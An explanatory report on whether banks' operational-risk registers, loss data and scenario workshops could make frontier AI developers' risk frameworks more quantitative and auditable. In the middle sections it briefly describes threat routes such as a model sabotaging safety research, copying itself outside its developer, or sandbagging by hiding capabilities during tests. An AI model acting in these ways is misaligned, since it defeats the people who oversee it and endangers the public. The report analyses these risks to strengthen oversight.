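# Could bank operational-risk methods give AI developers credible risk registers?

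## What do banks mean by operational risk, and what is a risk register for?

Operational risk is the risk that an organisation loses money because something goes wrong in its operations, such as a clerk entering the wrong amount, a trader hiding bad bets, a computer system failing or a flood closing the office. Banks distinguish it from credit risk (borrowers fail to repay) and market risk (prices move against what the bank holds). For about twenty-five years, supervisors have pressed banks to list their operational risks, quantify them and hold money against them. The list is called a risk register, and it gives each risk an owner, an estimated level, its safeguards and a plan of action. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now face demands to document their risks in a form that outsiders can check, and banks have long tried to do the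 same.

### The definition and its edges

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international body of bank supervisors, defines operational risk as the risk of loss from inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems, or from external events. This official definition appears in its current capital standard, *Calculation of RWA for operational risk*. (RWA stands for risk-weighted assets, the total from which supervisors work out a bank's minimum capital.) The Committee's rules take effect when national authorities adopt them. The definition includes legal risk, so fines, penalties and private settlements are operational losses, but it excludes strategic and reputational risk. A bank that buys the wrong competitor, or loses customers after a scandal, has not suffered an operational loss for that reason alone.

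Banks record only their own losses. The Basel Committee tells them to add up charges to their profit-and-loss accounts, legal and advisers' fees, repair costs and reserves for every event that costs at least €20,000 (national supervisors may raise the threshold to €100,000 for larger banks). A bank records nothing if a contractor causes a failure and pays for it, or if the bank overcharges a customer and refunds the money within the same accounting period. It records harm to other people only when that harm leads to a fine, a settlement or a refund in a later accounting period. This shortcut may be tolerable for a bank, but it is a poor one for an AI developer, because many of the harms that worry outsiders would fall on third parties and might never cost the company money.

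### How the category arose

Banks had always suffered fraud and clerical error but had no common name for them. Power (2003), in *The Invention of Operational Risk*, traced the label "operations risk" to a 1991 document from COSO, an American body that writes guidance on internal control. Few bankers used it until after the British bank Barings collapsed in 1995. Its trader Nick Leeson had bet on Asian markets, hidden the contracts from management and lost about $1 billion. The losses fitted neither of the existing categories, market risk and credit risk. Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2016), in *Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach*, recalled that the industry at first used the new term for any risk outside those two categories, which did little to help anyone assess it.

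In Power's view, the Committee was already reworking its 1988 capital rules, and Leeson's losses at Barings became the model case of operational risk only after the category existed. In June 1999 the Committee proposed that banks hold capital specifically for operational risk. The chief executive of one large international bank called the plan "the dopiest thing I have ever seen", according to O'Reilly's textbook chapter *Operational Risk*. Supervisors continued with the plan and listed more than 100 operational losses of over $100 million each.

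The Basel Committee started with a charge of 20% of a bank's existing minimum capital, a share based on observed practice rather than measured risk, and later cut it to 12%. Power quotes the economist Charles Goodhart's complaint that the new emphasis on operational risk was partly a "smokescreen" for an add-on to offset reductions elsewhere. Alongside the capital rules, the Committee developed guidance on managing the risk. It introduced its principles in 2003 and revised them in 2011, after the financial crisis, and again in *Revisions to the principles for the sound management of operational risk* (2021).

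### Eight business lines, seven event types

To compare losses, banks first had to sort them the same way. The Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the Committee, published Basel II, the rulebook that grew out of the 1999 proposals. Its annexes divide a bank into eight business lines: corporate finance, trading and sales, retail banking, commercial banking, payment and settlement, agency services, asset management, and retail brokerage. They also divide losses into seven event types, which gives a grid of 56 cells. The Barings loss belongs in the cell for internal fraud in trading and sales.

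In 2008 the Committee asked banks to fill the grid with real losses, and 119 of them did. The Basel Committee's *Results from the 2008 Loss Data Collection Exercise for Operational Risk* (2009) gives these shares for losses of €20,000 or more:

| Event type | Examples | Share of number | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal fraud | Unauthorised trades, theft by staff | 4.2% | 6.1% |
| External fraud | Forgery, hacking | 26.3% | 8.0% |
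| Employment practices and workplace safety | Discrimination claims, injury compensation | 17.5% | 6.0% |
| Clients, products and business practices | Aggressive sales, money laundering, product defects | 18.2% | 52.4% |
| Damage to physical assets | Natural disasters, terrorism | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| Business disruption and system failures | Software faults, power cuts | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Execution, delivery and process management | Data-entry errors, missed deadlines | 30.6% | 24.9% |

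A type of loss can be rare and still cost banks the most. External fraud in retail banking was the most frequent cell in the grid, with 7,312 losses a year across the participating banks, averaging roughly €83,000 each. Corporate finance had only about 100 losses a year under clients, products and business practices, but they averaged more than €25 million, which made this the costliest cell. A few giant cases made up much of that total, among them losses that North American banks suffered through accounting fraud at corporate clients. Losses were similarly concentrated across the whole collection, where the largest 20 of 10.6 million losses accounted for 29.5% of the money. A bank that ranked its risks by how often they occur would therefore put its effort in the wrong place, so a register needs separate estimates of frequency and severity.

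Sorting events into the grid takes judgment. "Model errors" appear among the examples for clients, products and business practices, while "model / system misoperation" appears under execution, so two careful people could put the same software failure in different cells. Basel II addressed this problem for business lines by requiring written definitions detailed enough for a third party to repeat the sorting.

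### What a register entry holds

Banks fill a register largely by self-assessment. The people who run a process map its steps and note where each could fail. They rate the risk as it would be without safeguards (inherent risk), judge how well the safeguards, or controls, work, and then rate the risk again with the controls counted (residual risk). The current guidelines, the Basel Committee's *Operational risk* (2026), describe the register as a place to collate this information for senior managers, risk committees and the board. An invented entry for a payments department might read as follows.

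| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Risk and cause | A clerk mistypes an account number and a transfer goes to a stranger |
| Event type | Execution, delivery and process management |
| Owner | Head of payments |
| Inherent risk | 20 lost transfers a year at €50,000 each: €1 million |
| Controls | A second clerk approves every transfer |
| Evidence on controls | Approvers caught 18 of 20 errors planted in a test |
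| Residual risk | 2 lost transfers a year: €100,000 |
| Indicator and limit | Misdirected transfers per month; alarm above three |
| Action | Automatic check of the payee's name by September |

If approvers catch 90% of 20 errors a year, two get through. But 18 catches in 20 trials is weak evidence for that rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%, so the residual figure could be anything from less than one lost transfer a year to six. The inherent figure is even less certain, because no bank runs its payments without controls to measure it. Staff have to infer it, usually from the errors that controls stopped and the ones they missed.

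Real entries are often vaguer than this. The guidelines let each bank choose its own scale, and many ratings amount to "high", "medium" or "low". But the Basel Committee does expect enough detail on causes, controls and how well the controls work for an independent reviewer to see how the bank reached its ratings. It also suggests checking the ratings against the frequency and size of the bank's later losses. If a risk that staff rated "low" produces a loss every month, for example, something is wrong with the self-assessment.

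### Who owns, who challenges, who audits

Self-assessment has a weakness because the people who rate a risk are also accountable for it. Banks deal with this by dividing the work among what they call the three lines of defence.

Each business unit is responsible for its own risks. It identifies them, sets up controls, and reports losses, failed controls and any risk that remains. A separate operational-risk function forms its own view of the unit's main risks and key controls, and challenges the unit's assessments. The Basel Committee wants evidence that this challenge was effective, so a signature alone is not enough. Internal audit, or another independent reviewer, examines both groups. It checks, among other things, whether the risk function is really independent and whether the bank's risk figures rest on sound inputs and assumptions.

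How independent the risk function needs to be depends on the bank's size. A small bank may manage with separate duties and independent reviews, but in a large one the risk function should report outside the units that generate the risk. The guidelines also list a related control, a holiday policy that keeps staff away from their duties for at least two consecutive weeks. A trader who hides losses finds it harder to keep hiding them while a colleague covers the desk.

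### Expected loss, unexpected loss and capital

A bank with millions of card customers knows it will lose money to fraud every year and can build the average yearly loss into its prices and budget. This average is the expected loss. The unexpected loss is the amount by which losses in a very bad year exceed the average.

The Basel Committee's *Advanced Measurement Approaches*, the Basel II chapter on banks with permission to use their own models, set a standard comparable to a 99.9% yearly loss, meaning a total that the bank should exceed in only one year in a thousand. Suppose a bank loses €10 million in an average year and its model puts the 99.9% yearly loss at €90 million. The expected loss is €10 million and the unexpected loss is the remaining €80 million. The bank must hold capital for the full €90 million unless it can show its supervisor that it has already measured and accounted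 for the expected loss, in which case it needs only €80 million. These proportions are realistic, since expected loss came to about 11% of operational-risk capital at the typical bank in the 2008 exercise.

Capital is money from the bank's owners that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors suffer. It doesn't prevent errors, such as a clerk mistyping an account number. Its first purpose is to keep the bank solvent after an unexpected loss and so, as Power notes, to lower the chance that one bank's failure causes others to fail. The Committee also hoped capital would encourage better risk management. Banks using their own models had to be able to allocate capital among business lines in a way that rewarded improvement, so that managers of a department that handled risk poorly would be penalised even in a year without accidents.

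### The four inputs

The Advanced Measurement Approaches (AMA), which the Committee has since replaced with a standard formula, let each bank choose its own model but required every model to use four inputs.

The first input was the bank's own losses over at least five years, or three when a bank was new to the system. These tie the estimate to what has happened at that bank, but they include few of the severe losses that matter most. In the 2008 exercise, the median bank had no recorded loss of €10 million or more. External losses, taken from public reports or a confidential industry pool, show what has happened to other banks, though a bank must still decide which of those events could happen to it. In scenario analysis, managers and risk specialists estimate how likely a severe event is and what it would cost, including events that no one has yet suffered. The remaining input covers the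 business environment and internal controls, using indicators such as staff turnover or overdue audit findings, so that the estimate can change when conditions do, before any loss occurs.

Each bank was largely responsible for justifying how much weight it gave each input. The Basel Committee accepted that scenarios and control indicators might outweigh loss data where large losses are rare and the record is short. That is reasonable, but it means that estimates of the largest losses depend most on judgment.

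### Three tests of a credible number

Supervisors cannot wait long enough to check a one-in-a-thousand-year loss estimate against actual losses, so US regulators concentrated on how banks produced the estimate. Their 2007 rule required the processes behind it to be "credible, transparent, systematic, and verifiable". The *Interagency Guidance on The Advanced Measurement Approaches for Operational Risk* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve, FDIC, OCC and OTS, restated this standard and applied it to how banks chose external losses, scaled those losses to their own size, and weighted each input.

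The standard for a risk register in any industry is whether evidence supports each number, whether an outsider can reproduce it, and whether it changes decisions.

Evidence can be past losses, tests of controls, or written expert reasoning. It should also show how much the risk estimate changes when the assumptions change. The Federal Reserve, FDIC, OCC and OTS asked for well-documented empirical support, with sensitivity analysis, when banks combined results from internal and external data. The payments entry only partly meets this standard, because 20 planted errors are too few to establish that the residual risk is two transfers a year.

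A reviewer who has the inputs and the written method should be able to reproduce a figure, or get something close to it, even if they think the method is bad. The Basel Committee therefore wanted auditors and supervisors to have easy access to a model's specifications and parameters. Reproducing a figure does not show that it is right, since two people can follow the same faulty method and get the same wrong answer, but it does let the second person find the fault.

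The question about decisions comes from the Committee's rule that a bank's measurement system must be part of its day-to-day risk management, with a prominent role in reports to managers and in the allocation of capital. A register that staff complete once a year for the supervisor, and that never delays a product or changes a budget, fails this test however good its calculations are. In the payments department, applying the test means asking what the head of payments does when a fourth transfer goes astray in one month.

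## What do AI developers record about their risks now?

The main document that a frontier AI developer publishes about its risks is a safety framework, a policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) counted twelve companies that had one. A safety framework starts from what a model can do, whereas a bank's register starts from an event, such as a transfer to the wrong account, and records how often it happens and what it costs.

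### From test result to safeguard

To write a framework, a developer picks a danger, such as an amateur making a biological weapon with a model's help. The developer describes how capable a model would have to be to make that danger serious, tests whether new models are that capable, and says which safeguards it will add once one is.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) follows this pattern for three kinds of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model rates "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" if it could open new ones. OpenAI then has to add safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it had strengthened this standard. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic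 damage. This definition gives a severity but no probability, so a reader cannot tell how small a chance of such harm would count as sufficiently minimized.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds called "critical capability levels". The company runs early-warning tests meant to show when a model is approaching one, and plans security and deployment measures in response.

In its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic defined capability levels, listed the safeguards that each one required, and committed to pause if it could not put them in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research institute. In February 2026, Anthropic stopped making that commitment unconditionally.

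Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, has four capability thresholds with two sets of safeguards for each. One set is what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do. The other is what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the second set alone, because if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

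A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons when it can significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use such a weapon. Anthropic plans to keep or improve its current protections, which include filters on what users ask and what the model answers, rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks (ways around the safeguards), and controls against theft of the model. For the industry, it recommends that a developer make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, but it gives no figure for "significantly".

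The test that should trigger the safeguards has also become less definite. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped naming its tests in advance and instead required its staff to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. It said its most accurate tests changed too often to specify beforehand. This is a sensible reason, but staff must now judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, and an outsider with the same test scores may judge differently.

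Anthropic's threshold for automated research is the most quantitative. One way to cross it is for models to become able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. Another is for the pace of AI progress to double, plausibly because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to still faster progress. Progress compounds under this definition, so if a normal year brings a ninefold improvement, a year at double pace brings two years of growth, or an 81-fold improvement. Anthropic revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July, and repeated revisions make even a numerical threshold hard to audit. The company concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

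### Verdicts in words

Anthropic's policy also commits it to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and these reports are the closest published equivalent to a register. For each threat, Anthropic describes what its models can do, which safeguards it has and how well they work, and how much risk remains, which a bank would call residual risk. A separate roadmap serves as an action plan. One goal in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* was to develop an in-house method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. The company set the goal in February 2026 with a target date of January 1, 2027, and recorded it as complete in October.

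On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) describes the Risk Reports as documents that "quantify risk across all our deployed models". Anthropic's first *Risk Report* (2026), from February, gives these overall assessments:

| Threat | Anthropic's assessment |
|---|---|
| A model sabotages the organisation that uses it | "Very low but not negligible" |
| Models automate research and development | "Very low" |
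| Models help people make known chemical or biological weapons | "Very low but not negligible" |
| Models help people make new chemical or biological weapons | "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" |

These are ratings, and a reader cannot tell whether "very low" means one chance in a thousand or one in a million. Anthropic comes closest to giving a number when it describes how bad sabotage could be. It is most concerned about cases that would raise the likelihood of a transformative global catastrophe by a large proportion, for example by 50% or more. But it gives no starting probability, so a reader cannot work out the absolute increase in risk.

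The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that in August, in its second Risk Report, Anthropic raised its rating for the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting on goals their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". Outsiders can't tell whether this means the risk is twice as high or a hundred times as high. Anthropic also disclosed that for eleven months it had run contractors' conversations with a model without the filters against biological weapons. A bank would log this as a failed control and reassess the residual risk, which is easier if the original rating included an estimate of how much the filters reduced the risk.

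Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) contains the outline of a calculation, which the LessWrong essay *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains. Anthropic lists eight ways in which misalignment could lead to catastrophe, such as a model slipping flaws into safety research or copying itself outside the company. It adds the risk from these eight routes to the risk from routes it has not thought of and from people or models who deliberately engineer a misaligned model. It then splits the risk from the eight routes by whether the misalignment is known, unknown and present everywhere, or unknown and present only in some situations. For each type it multiplies three terms, which amount to how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would do, and how likely the safeguards are to fail.

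This is the structure of a quantitative risk model, but Anthropic gives the probabilities in words. For instance, the chance that severe misalignment is present everywhere and has gone unnoticed is "very low", and the chance that safeguards fail to contain it is "somewhat low". If one reader takes "very low" as 1 in 1,000 and "somewhat low" as 1 in 5, the combined risk is 1 in 5,000. A second reader who takes the same words as 1 in 50 and 1 in 3 gets 1 in 150, which is about 33 times as high. The essay supports the attempt at formal reasoning but calls many of the arguments "hand-wavy". Several depend on Anthropic having seen no sign of a problem, which is reassuring only if its models are bad at hiding problems.

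Outsiders have checked parts of this work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, found in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the first report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR found the August report more persuasive. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)* (2026), for which it saw extensive private data, it agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) saw only the internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review but asked for no redactions. A bank would recognise all three reviews as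 independent challenge. However, there is no number to recalculate, so the reviews test whether the argument is convincing.

### A register with numbers in it

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has proposed something much closer to a bank's register. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) suggests that developers keep a register continuously up to date, with six fields for each risk. The right-hand column below is an invented entry for the risk that criminals use a model to carry out a cyberattack costing $500 million.

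| Field | What it records | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk owner | The person responsible for managing the risk | Head of cyber safeguards |
| Risk level | Inherent and residual risk of the riskiest model | 5% a year without safeguards, 1% with them |
| Key risk indicators | Measurable proxies for the level of risk | Model solves 60% of a set of hacking tasks |
| Mitigation status and key control indicators | Safeguards in place and measurable proxies for how well they work | Safeguards stop 80% of test attacks |
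| Mapping between the indicators | The control level required at each risk level, and the residual risk expected | At 60% of tasks, stop 80% of attacks; at 75%, stop 90% |
| Action plan | Next steps, with dates, people and resources | Safeguards team to reach 90% before the next model finishes training |

The mapping distinguishes this register from a list of worries. It starts with a risk tolerance, the level of risk the developer commits not to exceed. Campos and colleagues prefer a tolerance that combines a probability, a severity and a period of time, such as less than a 1% chance per year of $500 million in damage. Where severity is hard to quantify, they accept a description of the harm with a number for its probability. Their example is a 10% limit on the yearly chance that someone damages critical infrastructure with a language model's help.

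The developer then breaks the path to harm into steps. Criminals have to get access to the model, find a weakness in a company's software, write an attack and use it without being caught. Experts estimate the probability of each step for a model with a given level of skill. They might use a Delphi study, in which each expert gives estimates over several rounds and sees feedback in between. The developer can choose a test score as the key risk indicator because the experts have linked it to a probability of harm.

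The tolerance and the indicator determine how strong the safeguards must be. More generally, Campos and colleagues say that setting any two of these three quantities determines the third. Let R be the yearly probability of the attack without safeguards and T the tolerance. If safeguards stop a share c of attacks, the remaining risk is about R × (1 − c), so c must be at least 1 − T/R. In the invented entry, R is 5% and T is 1%, so the safeguards have to stop at least 80% of attacks. If a better model raises R to 10%, they have to stop at least 90%. If the developer cannot achieve the required control, it must stop development until it can.

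The estimate of R is the weak point, because the register's indicators can look fine even when it is wrong. If the experts put R at 5% and it is really 20%, safeguards that stop 80% of attacks leave a 4% risk, four times the tolerance. Campos and colleagues give a fictional rule in which a score of 60% on a hacking benchmark requires a certain level of security to keep risk within a 1% yearly limit. They admit in a footnote that such links are hard to establish with current methods. SaferAI has since used structured exercises with experts to try to estimate such probabilities for cyberattacks.

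Most of this would be familiar to bankers, since Basel Committee texts already covered both kinds of indicator by 2009. The bigger departure is Campos and colleagues' view that regulators should set the limit. They point to aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration requires catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. No regulator has set a comparable figure for AI. Until one does, Campos and colleagues want developers to state their own, because a company that chooses its safeguards has already accepted some level of risk, even if it hasn't written that level down.

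Their register would not by itself satisfy an outsider. They describe it as an internal tool for employees, and its six fields do not include the evidence behind a rating or the date of the last independent review.

### How the published frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues, also at SaferAI, measured how far developers are from this standard. In December 2025 they scored twelve companies' published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they derived from the same proposal by Campos and colleagues. They published all 780 scores, each with quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so others can check each score.

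Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve companies on every criterion would score 54%.

| Area | Median | Best of all twelve combined | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% | 55 points |
| Treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% | 33 points |
| Identification: finding risks | 16% | 47% | 31 points |
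| Analysis: tolerances, indicators and estimates | 17% | 39% | 22 points |

The gap is widest in governance, where banks have the most to offer. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk management was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Closing this gap doesn't require a scientific breakthrough. For example, a company can appoint a risk officer this month and base the job description on a bank's.

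On analysis, even the best practices combined reach only 39%. Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, often because companies used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. Most scored near zero on looking for risks not yet identified. For loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, companies mostly described research they hoped to do.

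Stelling and colleagues also found that companies left themselves discretion. Under many frameworks, the company "may consider" a serious step such as pausing development, but it is unclear who makes the final decision. Under several, companies judge risk relative to competitors, which could allow standards to fall across the whole industry. Companies also weakened some commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why.

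SaferAI both wrote the criteria and scored the companies against them, so a low score partly means that a company manages risk differently from how SaferAI would like. The researchers checked whether companies had made written commitments, but not how good those commitments were or whether companies kept them, so a developer with excellent practices and a short policy would score badly. The scores also predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy, which introduced the Risk Reports and loosened the promise to pause. The finding about tolerances has held up better, since Anthropic's current policy still sets no numerical limit on risk.

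### Should developers borrow from finance?

Malcolm Murray, a co-author of both SaferAI papers, argued in *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that AI companies were building risk management in isolation and giving new names to old ideas, such as calling a risk assessment an "evaluation". His more serious complaint was that engineers tend to start with the technology and leave out other factors, such as who would want to misuse it and what would hinder them. These omissions can make a risk estimate too low or too high.

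Murray would borrow a simple arrangement from banks, where each type of risk has one person responsible for it and these owners meet regularly as a committee to compare threats. He wrote that AI developers did not normally do this.

Murray also named four ways in which AI risk differs from the risks of any other single field, and looked for a teacher for each:

- It changes quickly, since a new model can make last quarter's estimate obsolete. Financial markets also move fast.
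- It often involves an adversary, such as a criminal or a misbehaving AI agent. Cybersecurity has methods for that.
- It is broad, running from harmful images to biological weapons. Large companies already manage a wide mix of legal, staffing and supply risks.
- It falls on society, while most risk management protects the organisation that does it. Environmental assessment deals with harm to outsiders.

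Finance offers lessons for only one of the four differences, and the match is loose. Murray's example is a firm losing millions in seconds on a trading floor, which is often a market loss rather than an operational one. Banks estimate operational risk from years of past losses, a method that suits slow change. The difference concerning society matters even more for this comparison, because banks record only their own losses.

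Stelling and colleagues add that indicators are less trustworthy for AI than for banks because a capable model might hide what it can do during a test, which researchers call sandbagging. A bank counting misdirected transfers each month doesn't usually face this problem, but banks have had people hide evidence, as Nick Leeson did with his trades at Barings.

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) recommended that companies make decisions mainly by capability thresholds and use risk limits to help choose those thresholds. They agreed that a limit on risk itself is more principled, since risk is what people care about, but judged that nobody could yet estimate the risk reliably enough to base decisions on it. A test score is an observed result, whereas a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe may be a guess that looks precise, and a manager could use it to justify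 approving a dangerous model.

This is a good argument against letting an estimate determine the decision, but a weaker one against recording the estimate. A threshold also rests on a guess, because someone had to decide the level of skill at which the danger becomes unacceptable. Deciding whether a model has reached that level can take judgment too. In February 2026 Anthropic said that ruling out that a model had reached one of its thresholds for automated research had become increasingly difficult and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". A developer could keep the threshold as its rule for stopping and also record the range of probabilities its experts gave, so that reviewers would have specific figures to dispute.

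### What the law makes developers write down

GovAI describes the voluntary frameworks as a foundation for rules in the European Union, California and New York, and all three now expect large developers to have a framework.

The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect society as a whole. A company can show that it complies by signing a code of practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. The code's safety and security chapter comes closest to what a bank supervisor would ask for. Signatories have to estimate the probability and severity of harm from each systemic risk, and report on each model before they put it on the market. But the code lets them give the estimate in numbers, words or a mixture, so "very low" can be an acceptable entry.

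California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally. The law sets its own severity threshold for a catastrophic risk, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, but it sets no maximum probability. Anthropic deliberately keeps that definition out of its scaling policy and addresses it in separate compliance documents. OpenAI (2026) also published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices align with California's law and the EU code.

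New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026).

California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation. This gives company lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording, because the state can test a promise to keep a risk below 1% a year much more easily than a promise to take further measures "as appropriate".

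## Can scenario workshops put numbers on AI risks?

A developer that wants to replace "very low" with a number has almost no history to calculate it from, because the catastrophes it worries about have not happened. Banks had a milder version of this problem with rare, severe losses, and most turned to scenario workshops, where a group of experts makes the estimates together. In 2008 supervisors surveyed 42 banks that were using the Advanced Measurement Approaches (AMA) or were serious candidates to do so. According to the Basel Committee's report on the survey, *Observed range of practice in key elements of Advanced Measurement Approaches* (2009), 38 of them (90%) gathered scenario estimates in workshops.

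### A bank workshop, step by step

Suppose a bank wants to know how bad a software failure that stops card payments for three days could be. (The numbers here are illustrative.)

The risk team first chooses a scenario, which should be severe but plausible, and decides how much of the bank it covers. In the survey, 79% of banks wrote scenarios that could affect the whole organisation, and the same share wrote them for single business lines. The card failure concerns one business line, retail banking.

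The team then sends the participants a briefing pack of past losses at their own bank and at others. If the pack lists four such failures at ten similar banks over ten years, that is four in 100 bank-years, or an average of one per bank every 25 years. In their 2011 guidance, the Federal Reserve, FDIC, OCC and OTS told banks to choose this material by a systematic process. An organiser who picks cases by hand can bias the participants' estimates.

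At the meeting, a facilitator asks about frequency and severity separately. Participants estimate how often a failure this long would happen, what it would typically cost, and what amount only one in ten such failures would exceed. Suppose they answer once in 100 years, €40 million and €150 million. Multiplying 1/100 by 1/10 gives a loss above €150 million once in 1,000 years.

Someone from outside the business unit then challenges the estimate, asking why it is once in 100 years when the pack suggests once in 25. The participants may have a good reason, such as a second data centre that the other banks lacked. If they don't, they revise the frequency, and a loss above €150 million becomes a once-in-250-year event.

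The bank writes down the estimates and the reasons for them, so next year's panel can see where the 25 years came from. But in 2006 the Basel Committee observed that banks tended to document scenarios less thoroughly than the rest of their AMA work.

Banks also revise their estimates between scheduled reviews when certain events occur. In the 2008 survey, 79% of banks updated scenarios after a major reorganisation or merger, 74% after a major operational loss and 67% when they introduced a new business or product. Only 57% did so after a major change in computer systems, the change most likely to matter for card payments. The equivalent trigger for an AI developer would be the release of a more capable model.

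A developer can copy everything in this procedure except the briefing pack. Without 100 company-years of data on comparable disasters, a reviewer has no record to check the panel's first answer against.

### How panels go wrong

The survey also asked banks which of five known biases they explicitly addressed in their scenario process. Fewer than half addressed any one of them.

| Bias | What happens | Example at an AI developer | Banks that addressed it |
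|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | People read too much into a few observations | After six months without an incident, staff call the risk of sabotage by a model negligible | 40% |
| Motivational bias | Someone gains from a particular answer | A manager whose launch depends on a "low" rating estimates 1% instead of 3% | 33% |
| Availability | People overrate events that they remember easily | A week after a publicised jailbreak, a panel ranks jailbreaks above theft of the model | 31% |
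| Partition dependence | People spread probability evenly over the categories in front of them | A form lists three types of attack and "other", and staff give each about 25% | 26% |
| Anchoring | People start from a figure they have seen and adjust it too little | A panel sees last quarter's 1% and settles on 1.2% for a far more capable model | 26% |

Some of these errors can be large. Six quiet months are weak evidence of safety, since even at a true rate of six incidents a year, about one half-year in twenty would have none. In the partition example, the designer of the form could split "other" into three named types. Staff who spread their estimates evenly over the six boxes would then raise their estimate for those attacks from 25% to 50% without any new information.

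Anchoring especially distorts estimates of rare events. The Basel Committee noted that people who adjust too little from a starting figure give ranges that are too narrow and understate the extremes, which banks hold these workshops to estimate.

US regulators recommended carefully structured questions, a defined way of reaching decisions, and a range of possible frequencies and severities. These measures help with most of the biases in the table, but less with motivational bias, because a manager who wants to launch can skew a range as easily as a single number. Workshops can counter this by including people who gain nothing from the answer.

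The survey measured whether banks said they addressed each bias, so a bank could answer yes even if all it had was one slide in a training session. Practice also varied by region. Six of the ten North American banks addressed anchoring, but only two of the 20 in the European group did. The Committee concluded that banks lacked consistent controls on bias, even though these banks were among the most advanced in the field and supervisors checked their work.

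### Why US regulators kept scenarios apart from losses

In 2011 the Federal Reserve, FDIC, OCC and OTS warned that it was difficult to combine a bank's loss records and workshop estimates credibly in one model. They said they would scrutinise any bank that tried.

Suppose a bank has ten years of records, in which the largest loss is €8 million, and a workshop adds a €100 million loss that the panel expects once in 50 years. If the bank enters this in its records as a real loss, the data will show one such loss in ten years, five times as often as the panel expects. The bank can correct this by giving the imagined loss less weight. But the weight is another judgment, and it largely determines how bad the model's worst years look. A reader of the final figure can no longer tell how much of it comes from recorded losses and how much from judgment.

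The regulators preferred banks to use scenarios as a benchmark. A bank would build one model from real losses and another from scenarios, then compare them. Suppose the loss model gives an exposure of €80 million, with a confidence interval from €60 million to €110 million. If the scenario model gives €100 million, the two are statistically compatible and the bank uses €100 million. If it gives €200 million, the bank has to investigate both models, since either could be wrong.

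If both models seemed sound but disagreed, the bank could adjust its estimate to reflect the scenarios, provided that an independent reviewer approved the change. The regulators would accept a downward adjustment only in "extremely limited circumstances". They allowed a bank to use scenarios as its main model only in rare cases, when it could document that it had too little data, and expected it to keep collecting more.

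This case is rare in banking but normal for catastrophic AI risks. A developer has no loss model to compare with a workshop's estimate, so the estimate depends entirely on the panel's judgment. A careful register would at least mark which numbers come from incidents, which from tests and which from opinion.

### SaferAI's estimates for cybercrime

SaferAI, which proposed the six-field register, has carried out the closest AI counterpart to a bank's scenario programme. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to ransomware, sabotage of power grids and espionage by states. They calculated the expected yearly damage from each one as the product of four factors:

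number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per successful attack

They broke the attack into steps, such as getting into a network and then moving from one machine to another. For each step, they asked how likely an attacker was to succeed after completing the previous one. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that the whole attack works.

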